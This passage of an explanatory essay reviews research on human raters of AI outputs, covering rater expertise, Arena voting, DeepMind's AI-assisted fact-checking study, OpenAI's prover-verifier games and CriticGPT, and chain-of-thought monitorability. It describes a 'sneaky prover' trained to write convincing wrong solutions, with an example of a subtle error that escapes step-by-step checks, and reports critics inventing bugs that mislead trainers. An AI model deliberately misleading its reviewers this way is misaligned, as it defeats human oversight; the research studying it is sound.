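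Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command at the same level of quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways too. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, which had a commercial interest in the comparison.

As a check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer to a different request. Workers rated it below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they also marked it as containing more factual errors and contradictions, which shouldn't depend on the request. The researchers suspect that workers formed a general impression first and that it influenced their other ratings. A separate accuracy rating may therefore still reflect opinions about style unless people without the relevant knowledge leave it blank.

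### Whether experts judge differently

If lack of knowledge is the problem, experts should reach different verdicts from other raters, and they sometimes do. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compares how experts and crowd workers labeled replies to people who described their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where the median expert judged the reply dismissive, at least one crowd worker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One mistaken worker out of three is enough for a conversation to count, so an error rate of about 20% per worker would produce the 48% figure.

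Expertise made less difference in a comparison of answers to mental health questions. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports that both general users and therapists rated language models' answers above those of human therapists. The models' answers may have been better, or therapists may respond to a clear and encouraging tone as other people do. Despite these ratings, the therapists were reluctant to recommend the models for anything beyond general information.

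Experts can also skip checks that their knowledge equips them to make. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten experts tested a system that answers scholarly questions. They were strict about numbers, tables and mathematics, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. The others found wrong citations by chance.

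Experts also disagree with each other on hard items. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), subject-matter experts classified 20 texts by fixed rules. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the ten texts where language models agreed most, but only 60% of the time on the ten where the models agreed least. Crowd workers had relatively low agreement on both sets. A specialist's judgment on a hard case may therefore be the best available but still too unreliable to use as a gold label.

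Some people who claim expertise don't have the kind a task requires. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people could tell if "they" in a text referred to one person or several. Prolific workers who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, and those who hadn't were right 69.0% of the time. Local students of English, who were not native speakers, scored 80.8%. The researchers suspect that Prolific's description didn't make clear that expertise in English meant linguistics. A qualification test would have identified workers who lacked that expertise before the work began.

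### Votes from the public

Wen and colleagues trained one of their reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. Visitors learn the models' names only after voting, and can also vote for a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a total of more than 3 million votes. The site turns the votes into ratings using methods that include the Bradley–Terry formula, so it scores models in much the same way as a reward model scores answers.

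Visitors know what they meant by their own prompts, but nobody checks whether they can judge the answers. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 135,634 votes on 53 models from April to July 2025. More than 1,000 of the prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there". The two replies often hardly differed, but voters still picked a winner 79% of the time. Jung and colleagues treat these choices as arbitrary noise, but some may reflect a shared taste, such as a preference for warmer greetings, which more votes would not cancel out.

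About 30% of the prompts concerned programming and software development. This makes the ranking less representative of the public, but many of the people who voted on those prompts could presumably run the code they received. Because the ranking combines their votes with votes on medical or legal questions, readers can't tell from it which votes were based on knowledge.

Companies consult leaderboards when choosing a model, so developers have a commercial interest in ranking highly. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as summarized in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), found that some developers privately tested many variants of a model on a leaderboard site and published only the best result. It also found that the site showed closed commercial models more often than open ones, which gave their developers more data on what voters like.

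Publishing only the best result inflates a rating even if all the variants are equally good. With ten such variants, if each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will be about 15 points too high on average. If the variants do differ, the developer selects the one voters like most, which is a mild form of training on their approval.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive outputs are to typical users. That conclusion is too strong for prompts whose answers voters can check, such as code, but it is a reasonable worry for other prompts.

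### Hiring specialists

Google's contractors already included people with advanced degrees when the rule changed. GlobalLogic began hiring "super raters" for Google in 2023. According to Fraizer, they usually had a master's degree or a doctorate and did the same kind of work as general raters, whose pay started at $16 an hour. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) cites a WIRED report that GlobalLogic eventually hired as many as 2,000 super raters. GlobalLogic paid them $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through subcontractors earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

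A degree helps a rater only with prompts in the right field. A historian who rates an answer about chemotherapy is a layperson on that subject. Specialists therefore need a system that sends them suitable prompts. The earlier rule, which let raters skip prompts outside their expertise, was a crude version of such a system.

Human specialists may soon lose this work. Goreja reports that GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 raters in August 2025, and that internal documents suggested the company was training an AI system that could take over the rating. The system's quality would depend partly on whether the raters whose judgments trained it had understood what they rated.

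Other companies pay specialists to write difficult questions instead of choosing between answers. *Training LLMs On My Loved Ones' Data*, a first-hand account published by Reboot, describes an advertised rate of $50 an hour for writing questions and $25 for reviewing other people's. Writers earn nothing for a question that the model quickly gets right. A Pulitzer Center investigation found that companies post thousands of advertisements for highly skilled AI tutors without promising them any work.

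The essay in Reboot credits data of this kind with helping OpenAI and DeepMind reach gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That is one worker's opinion, and it concerns mathematics, where a developer can check a final answer without asking anyone which solution they prefer, so it provides little evidence about specialists who rate medical advice. To measure the effect of using specialists, a developer would have to collect ratings of the same answers from specialists and from general raters, train a separate model on each set, and have other experts count the errors without knowing which model made them.

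## Fact-checkers shown an AI's evidence, reasoning and verdicts (2025)

Companies can't hire a specialist for every prompt, but they can give ordinary raters an AI assistant that does some of the checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by showing groups of raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's work, from plain search results to a full report with a verdict, and measuring how often each group judged correctly.

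Raters who saw quotations from web pages were more accurate than raters without help. Those who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the assistant was right, but when it was wrong they judged correctly less than half the time. In a later round with more experienced raters, the quotations no longer helped.

### Checking one sentence at a time

The test set contained 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the user's request and the whole answer but judged only one sentence. In a typical example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the rater has to check the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilize algae.

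The gold labels came from a separate group of people trained in fact-checking. Three of them judged each sentence, and the majority verdict became the gold label. Jain and colleagues used single sentences rather than whole answers because they could get more trustworthy gold labels that way.

The raters for the experiments came from Prolific and were selected for general competence, not for skill in fact-checking. They worked in one-hour sessions after completing a tutorial and answering every question correctly on a short quiz. They could search the web. Verdicts of "unsupported" and "disputed" counted as "inaccurate", and "can't confidently assess" counted as a mistake, just as a wrong verdict did.

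The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on fact-checks written by people. It worked in five steps:

1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. Explain whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

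The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded outputs that broke the required format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and its confidence was the share of the remaining outputs that agreed. If the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the AI's answer is "accurate" with a confidence of about 0.61. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because there are only two possible verdicts. It measures consistency, so if every run relies on the same mistaken web page, the AI's answer will be wrong with a confidence of 1. On this test set, higher confidence did go with higher accuracy.

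### Sending the uncertain sentences to people

The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. Taking a majority vote of about five ratings per sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6%, although an appendix to the paper gives 84.7%. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The lower actual figures suggest that some sentences misled most of their raters.

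A developer who looked only at these totals would drop the human raters. But the AI was much weaker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower. It was right about 60.5% of them, against 71.3% for the human majority. On the other 1,638 sentences, these figures imply that the AI was right about 92.4% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore kept the AI's verdict where its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority elsewhere, a method they call confidence-based hybridization. The combined accuracy was

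(1,638 × 0.924 + 280 × 0.713) / 1,918 ≈ 89.3%.

This is 1.6 percentage points better than the AI alone, or about 30 more correct verdicts. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.62 because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences would probably be smaller. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI, so the gain didn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

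When raters also saw the assistant's evidence, combined accuracy reached 91.3%. That run was open to people who had taken part in earlier rounds, so the improvement may not have come from the evidence.

### What each form of assistance did

In the main comparison, nine groups of raters each used a different version of the assistant, and a tenth group worked without it. The most important results concern the 280 low-confidence sentences, because those are the ones a developer would send to people. The figures are for single raters because each sentence had too few ratings for a majority vote.

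Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk she gave before the results were ready, explained why overall accuracy is not enough to judge an assistant. An assistant can raise the average and still make raters worse than they would have been alone whenever it is wrong. The researchers therefore separated the sentences the assistant had judged correctly from those it had judged incorrectly, and defined two kinds of failure:

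- **Under-reliance** is how often raters give the wrong verdict when the assistant is right.
- **Over-reliance** is how much more often raters give the wrong verdict than unassisted raters do when the assistant is wrong.

The table shows raters' accuracy in both situations. Jain and colleagues give some of these results only in a chart, so figures marked ≈ are estimates from the overall accuracies and regression coefficients they report.

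| What raters saw | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | ≈71% | ≈65% | 68.7% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | ≈78–82% | ≈53–57% | ≈69–71% |
| Verdict only | ≈78–82% | ≈53–57% | ≈69–71% |
| Verdict and confidence | ≈78% | ≈53% | ≈68% |
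| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | ≈45% | 69.8% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | ≈46% | ≈69% |
| Debate | ≈69% | ≈58% | 64.9% |

Some raters saw only the assistant's search results, which listed its queries and the pages it had found, with links and short excerpts. The results made almost no difference to accuracy, and these raters took longer per sentence than any other group. Even unassisted raters could search the web, so the results probably gave raters little they could not have found themselves.

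The evidence was a short numbered list of quotations that the assistant had picked from those results. Accuracy rose by 8 points when the assistant was right and didn't fall when it was wrong. WebGPT's labelers also judged claims against quoted passages, but the model that wrote the answer had chosen the passages. Here the assistant chose the quotations as a separate fact-checker, trained to look for contradicting as well as supporting pages.

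Raters who saw the assistant's reasoning also saw its evidence, and the reasoning explained whether each claim was accurate. When the assistant was wrong, raters who saw the reasoning without a verdict seem to have done worse than unassisted raters, but the difference was not statistically significant. They may have been able to infer the hidden verdict from the reasoning, for example when it said that several sources confirmed a claim.

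The verdict alone had a similar effect, and the drop when it was wrong was again not statistically significant. The drop was significant when the confidence score appeared beside the verdict, but the estimates for the two groups are almost the same, so this doesn't show that the score made things worse. The score did fail as a warning, though. The assistant labeled a confidence of 65% as "low", so raters who saw the score would have seen a low one on all 280 sentences, and they still followed wrong verdicts.

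Showing evidence, reasoning and a verdict together had the largest effects in both directions. Under-reliance was 14%, the lowest of any form, while over-reliance was about 16 points. Adding the confidence score changed little.

In the debate version, raters saw two complete reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. This avoided significant over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters when the assistant was right. Jain and colleagues suspect that raters ignored the reports, which were twice as long as the next longest form of assistance. They also had not trained the model to argue both sides, so a better version of debate might work.

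The harm from wrong reports is better established than the benefit of evidence. For both versions that combined reasoning with a verdict, the probability of a drop this large occurring by chance was below 0.1%. Evidence was the only one of the nine forms that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). If no form had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 37% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% threshold. Accuracy with evidence was also not significantly higher than with most of the other forms.

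### When to show a verdict

Suppose the assistant is right with probability a, and the accuracies in the table stay the same as a changes. A rater who sees only the evidence is then right 0.793a + 0.640(1 − a) of the time, and one who also sees the reasoning and verdict is right 0.86a + 0.45(1 − a) of the time.

| Assistant's accuracy | Rater with evidence | Rater with evidence, reasoning and verdict |
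|---|---|---|
| 60.5% | 73.3% | 69.8% |
| 75% | 75.5% | 75.8% |
| 90% | 77.8% | 81.9% |

Showing raters the assistant's verdict improves their accuracy if the assistant is right more than about 74% of the time. But once the assistant is right more than about 76% of the time, the developer would get more correct verdicts by using it without a rater. Showing the verdict could therefore be the best choice only in the narrow range between these figures. The exact numbers would differ for other tasks and raters, but a verdict is generally most useful to raters when the assistant is reliable, which is also when raters have the least to add.

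Routing makes this worse because it sends people the sentences on which the assistant is most often wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore advise developers to test a form of assistance on the items that raters will receive. A report that helps on a random sample of sentences could do harm on the difficult ones.

### Information to judge with and verdicts to copy

The table also gives a rough idea of how often the assistant's verdict replaced the rater's own. Imagine that a share d of raters copy the verdict and the rest judge as well as unassisted raters. Their combined accuracy would be

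d + (1 − d) × 0.713 when the assistant is right, and

(1 − d) × 0.615 when it is wrong.

For raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict, d is about 51% when the assistant was right and 27% when it was wrong. The two shares would be equal if raters had copied without thinking, so these raters were judging the reports to some extent, and correct reports convinced them more often. Wrong reports still did as much damage as if more than a quarter of raters had simply copied them.

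For raters who saw only evidence and search results, the same calculation gives 28% when the assistant was right and 0% when it was wrong. This is consistent with raters using the quotations to judge for themselves. A quotation can be true and relevant even when the assistant draws the wrong conclusion from it, but a rater who reads the assistant's conclusion first has less reason to look for another.

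A sample report in the paper shows that the assistant's explanation can omit relevant evidence. The assistant is checking whether strawberries provide a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs each day. Its explanation compares two of its quotations, which give an adult's daily requirement as 40 milligrams and the vitamin C in 100 grams of strawberries as 58.8 milligrams. It omits another quotation on the same list, which puts fresh strawberries at 5 to 50 milligrams per 100 grams and calls the amount highly variable. The verdict, "accurate", may well be right, but only a rater who reads the quotations will know that the sources disagree.

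How the researchers chose which report to show may have added to the problem. Among the outputs that agreed with the majority verdict, they picked the one scored highest by a reward model they had trained on people's preferences between fact-checks. When the verdict was wrong, raters therefore saw whichever wrong report the reward model predicted people would like best. Jain and colleagues did not test whether a randomly chosen report would have misled fewer raters.

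Carelessness doesn't explain the over-reliance well. Raters read warnings in both the tutorial and the report that the assistant could be wrong, and those with any form of assistance spent longer on each sentence than unassisted raters. In another experiment, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay to anyone who got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unassisted raters then got 67.1% of the sentences the assistant had misjudged right, up from 61.4% without the bonus, so the money seems to have made them try harder. But raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict still got only about 40% of those sentences right.

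Shah and colleagues, who warned of over-reliance, treat it as a problem of how to present information. The evidence-only version fits that view, because the assistant did the same work for it as for the full report, and the researchers changed only how much of that work the rater saw.

### Raters who gained practice

The benefit of evidence did not last into the third round, when Jain and colleagues opened the task to everyone in their pool, including people who had worked on earlier rounds or on other teams' fact-checking tasks. Unassisted raters correctly judged 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round, and 74.1% of the 280 low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the second round.

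These raters did no better with evidence than without it. The complete report, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered their overall accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, a significant drop. When the researchers combined the raters' majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts, accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted raters, 90.5% with raters shown evidence and 88.9% with raters shown the complete report.

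Without the evidence, experienced raters reached almost the same figure as the earlier 91.3%, so much of the improvement over 89.3% probably came from the raters rather than the evidence.

Jain and colleagues attribute the change mainly to practice. This is plausible, because a rater who has learned to search needs less help finding a good quotation but can still be misled by a wrong verdict. But the study compared groups rather than following individuals, and the better raters may have been more likely to return. Some may also have remembered sentences from earlier rounds. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests an assistant on new recruits can't assume it will still help them a few months later.

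### Explanations in other experiments

Researchers in human-computer interaction had already seen explanations help and harm in this way. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test. They chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as the people. People and AI together did better than either alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not improve accuracy further. The explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out.

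Bansal and colleagues also noticed that earlier studies in favor of explanations had used AI systems that were far more accurate than the people they assisted. In one of these studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% with assistance. The explanations improved people's accuracy, but the AI alone was still more accurate, at 87.0%.

The closest comparison to DeepMind's is in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), in which 80 crowd workers checked claims using either a language model's explanations or a search engine. The workers relied too much on wrong explanations. Si and colleagues concluded that an explanation may not be a reliable substitute for reading the retrieved passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences.

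More recent studies look at the long reasoning that models now produce before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong, and most participants could not solve the problems themselves. Each of five groups saw a different kind of explanation.

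| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The table supports this weakly for one-sided arguments and not at all for reasoning, since people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so even the 7-point improvement from two-sided arguments could be due to chance. If it is real, it suggests that a short case for and against an answer can work better than DeepMind's two full reports.

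Participants found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more than any other explanation, even though they accepted wrong answers most often when they saw it. A developer who chose an assistant based on what raters liked could easily pick the one that misleads them most.

Some flaws in reasoning are also much harder to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, along with a model's reasoning. They had inserted a contradiction, an invented detail or a missing step into some of the explanations. Workers reported an error 69% of the time when there was a contradiction and 66% when a detail was invented, but only 39% when a step was missing. Since 15.5% also reported an error in sound reasoning, the real detection rates were lower. The strawberry report has the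 harder kind of flaw, because its explanation leaves something out but contains nothing that looks wrong.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning. Words such as "definitely" and "obvious" reduced the odds that workers reported an error by about 40%, but had little effect on how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the system. The questions were moral ones, on which people may reasonably differ, so the results may not apply directly to fact-checking.

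### How far the results extend

Fact-checking suits routing because the AI's confidence was informative and people did better where it was low. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Jain led, tested nine datasets, including expert science questions, long texts and dialogues with deception. On the eight that left room for improvement, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and routing raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even perfect routing could not have raised accuracy above 77.8%. The model's confidence also did little to identify those items, because it was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

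Xu and colleagues then showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation, for the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model's was 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. The improvement came mainly from questions the model had answered correctly. On questions it had answered incorrectly, people's accuracy rose by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

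Accuracy improved on some tasks when the model split a question into parts and people answered the parts it was unsure of. It rose by 25 points on the hard questions about long stories but didn't improve on the deception tasks, perhaps because the parts dealt with what the conversation was about instead of whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone.

DeepMind's raters faced an easier problem than many raters do in preference training. They judged one sentence at a time, so they did not have to catch answers that mislead by omission. They also did not have to judge how well an answer met a request or compare it with a second answer. The raters were not specialists, and a quotation about chemotherapy may be as hard for them to understand as the claim it supports. A doctor might gain more from the same quotation, or might not need it.

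Accuracy is also only an indirect measure of understanding. A rater who copies a correct verdict gets the same score as one who reads the sources and works it out, so the 86% in the table includes both. Jain and colleagues acknowledge a related problem in their measure of over-reliance, which treats an assistant as wrong whenever its verdict is wrong, even if its evidence was sound. An experiment could separate copying from judging by attaching wrong verdicts to sound evidence. Raters who understood the evidence would reject those verdicts, and the share who accepted them would show how much of the accuracy came from copying.

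## Solutions and critiques written so that people can check them (2024 to 2026)

DeepMind's raters were least accurate when a full report argued for a wrong verdict. In 2024, two OpenAI teams tried to make mistakes easier to find. One trained a model to write solutions that a reader can check, and the other trained a model to point out errors in code.

### Correct answers that people could not check

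In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues first rewarded a model only for correct answers to grade-school math problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on more optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where a human check would be most useful. Wen and colleagues had rewarded their models for winning approval, but in this study the solutions became harder to judge even though the reward did not depend on readers.

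### The helpful prover, the sneaky prover and the verifier

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other. The larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely they are to be correct. Ideally, the prover would write only correct solutions and the verifier would accept them all (completeness). The verifier would also reject every wrong solution that a similar prover could write (soundness). The researchers aimed only to approximate both properties.

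The prover has two roles, and its prompt tells it which one to play. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As the sneaky prover, it earns a reward for convincing solutions that are wrong. Each round has three steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
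2. They train the prover in both roles against this verifier.
3. They add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, then start the next round with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that worked in one round therefore tends to fail in the next, because the new verifier has seen examples of it.

To calculate the reward, the researchers compare each solution's verifier score with the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. For a solution that scores 2 points above the average, the rewards are as follows:

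| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
| Correct or wrong, below average | −1 | −1 |

The last row matters most for legibility because a correct solution that doesn't convince the verifier gets no more reward than an unconvincing wrong one. The helpful prover therefore has to write solutions that a weak reader can check.

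Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but it worked less well. They suspect the two roles quickly developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without finding mistakes.

The results also depended on the verifier's size. The main experiments used a verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one solution to a question about a father's age ended with "385 dollars". A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, and the prover's solutions were hard to read.

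### What people could check after training

In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions from the helpful prover, the starting model and the model trained only for correctness. They had 45 seconds per solution and could not use a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers showed them correct and wrong solutions in balanced numbers and collected 15,983 judgments. They excluded four people whose results were indistinguishable from guessing.

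People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly as the rounds progressed. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's, and more of them were correct. The researchers were surprised that the improvement with a small verifier carried over to human readers.

The scoring did not quite match the instructions. The researchers told contractors to judge the whole solution but classified solutions by their final answers, so a contractor who rejected a faulty argument that reached the right answer may have lost credit.

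The wrong solutions in this test were the helpful prover's own mistakes. An earlier pilot tested deliberately misleading solutions on ten people, who had a minute for each one. They caught fewer of the sneaky prover's errors in later rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

One of OpenAI's examples shows why the later errors were harder to catch. Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. The sneaky prover's solution multiplies Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which makes Shawna 15, and then correctly multiplies 15 by 5 to get 75 for her father. A reader who checks only whether each step follows from the previous result will miss the mistake.

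### What legibility cost

The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, with half the improvement, according to OpenAI. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax.

Whether the tax is worth paying depends on what a developer wants from the reviewers. Suppose the starting model is right 60% of the time, training for correctness raises this to 90%, and legibility training raises it to 75%. Suppose also that reviewers misjudge 30% of the less legible solutions and 15% of the legible ones, whether or not the solutions are right. The share of approved solutions that are right is then

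less legible: (0.90 × 0.70) / (0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30) ≈ 95%

legible: (0.75 × 0.85) / (0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15) ≈ 94%.

In this example, legibility helps a developer who trains on the verdicts, but not a user who receives only approved solutions. The developer benefits because approval is much better evidence that a legible solution is correct. Reviewers approve correct solutions 5.7 times as often as incorrect ones when the solutions are legible, but only 2.3 times as often when they aren't.

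The legibility tax may also be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem as well as it can and training another to turn the result into a readable proof. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) developed this idea into a game in which a "translator" must make the solution checkable while keeping the solver's answer.

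A more serious limitation is that the training needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether a solution is correct. Kirchner and colleagues used only grade-school math, where a program can check the result. For medical advice or long reports, a developer would have to hope that a model trained on math also writes answers people can check, and the researchers did not test whether it does.

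### Critiques of code with planted bugs

Another way to help raters is to leave the output unchanged and show them a critique of it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues had already tried this with summaries at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). Labelers who saw a model's critiques found more flaws, including serious ones, and rated the summaries lower. They took only slightly longer, mainly because they wrote more critiques. They edited 15.3% of the model critiques they used, which could mean the critiques were good or labelers accepted them too readily.

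*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to code. Its model, CriticGPT, takes a request and the code that ChatGPT wrote for it, quotes passages from the code and comments on possible errors. In one example, the code should open files only in a folder called "/safedir", but it checks only whether the file's path starts with that name. A file in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass, and CriticGPT flags this error.

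Training a critic requires knowing which critiques are right, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this rule. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, and could easily tell which ones mentioned the bug because they already knew about it.

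CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found far more planted bugs than human reviewers. The reviewers came from the group that supplied ChatGPT's training data and reported a median of five years of Python experience. They could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on a typical review. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to the reviewers' shorter lists of comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

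Raters preferred the models' critiques of code with planted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time. The evidence is less clear for naturally occurring bugs. According to the paper's abstract, raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, but OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives 63% as the rate at which they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's.

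The researchers also gave reviewers CriticGPT's comments as a draft to revise. These teams of reviewer and model covered the serious problems more completely than people working alone and about as completely as CriticGPT alone. Reviewers often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. In a blind comparison, raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted reviewers more than 60% of the time.

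### Invented bugs

CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. It did this less often than ChatGPT but much more often than people, who also made fewer trivial complaints. The teams fell between people and CriticGPT, so reviewers removed some but not all of the false reports. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about an invented bug.

Longer critiques tend to find more real bugs but also report more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this tradeoff by generating 28 candidate critiques and adding a bonus to each one's reward model score for every passage it commented on. They then chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produces a longer critique, but they don't know which length would be best for training.

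The best length probably depends on how common bugs are. For example, a rater working alone might reject 30% of faulty programs and 5% of sound ones. If the rater had a critic and believed its every warning, those rates might rise to 80% and 40%.

| Share of programs with a bug | Rater alone is right | Rater who believes the critic is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| 10% | 88.5% | 62.0% |

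McAleese and colleagues tested the critics mainly on code with a known bug. This is a good way to measure how many bugs the critics find, but it shows little about the harm of false warnings on correct code.

OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters judged "flawless" answers similarly poor only 6% of the time.

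The difference suggests that the critic found mistakes that people had missed, but it overstates the effect of reading a critique. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, while the 6% appears to cover answers rated flawless in general. Some reviewers may also have been persuaded by a false criticism.

Reviewers who revise a model's draft may accept too much of it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators corrected labels suggested by an AI system. They showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors to save work. Those who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer wrong labels in place, although more than half hadn't answered the survey about their attitudes to AI. Extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

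McAleese and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that a model trained with the help of critiques writes better code. They noted that it might not if the critic makes the same mistake repeatedly, which can introduce a consistent bias into the labels. Their examples were also short, and CriticGPT's comments each refer to one place in the code, while a bug in a large program may involve several.

### Scoring a model's own reasoning

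Many models now write out a long piece of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This could show raters why the model chose its answer, if they can follow the reasoning and it includes the important steps.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose scoring a model's reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user who asked the question could follow the reasoning, which must be in the user's language. Coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step that this user would need to reach the same answer. The researchers developed the scores to help people notice when a model is planning something harmful.

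A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigns the scores. To test it, the researchers encoded some chains of thought or replaced words with nonsense, and the legibility scores dropped to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. When they removed important steps, the coverage scores fell. On difficult science, mathematics and reasoning problems, five models scored 97.3 to 99.9% for legibility and 95.3 to 99.4% for coverage.

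These scores are high partly because the standard for legibility is modest. Reasoning can score 4 even if it is confused or wrong, as long as a person could follow it. The researchers also scored only chains of thought that led to correct answers, to avoid penalizing a model for being confused by a hard problem. The results therefore provide no evidence about whether people would notice when the reasoning goes wrong.

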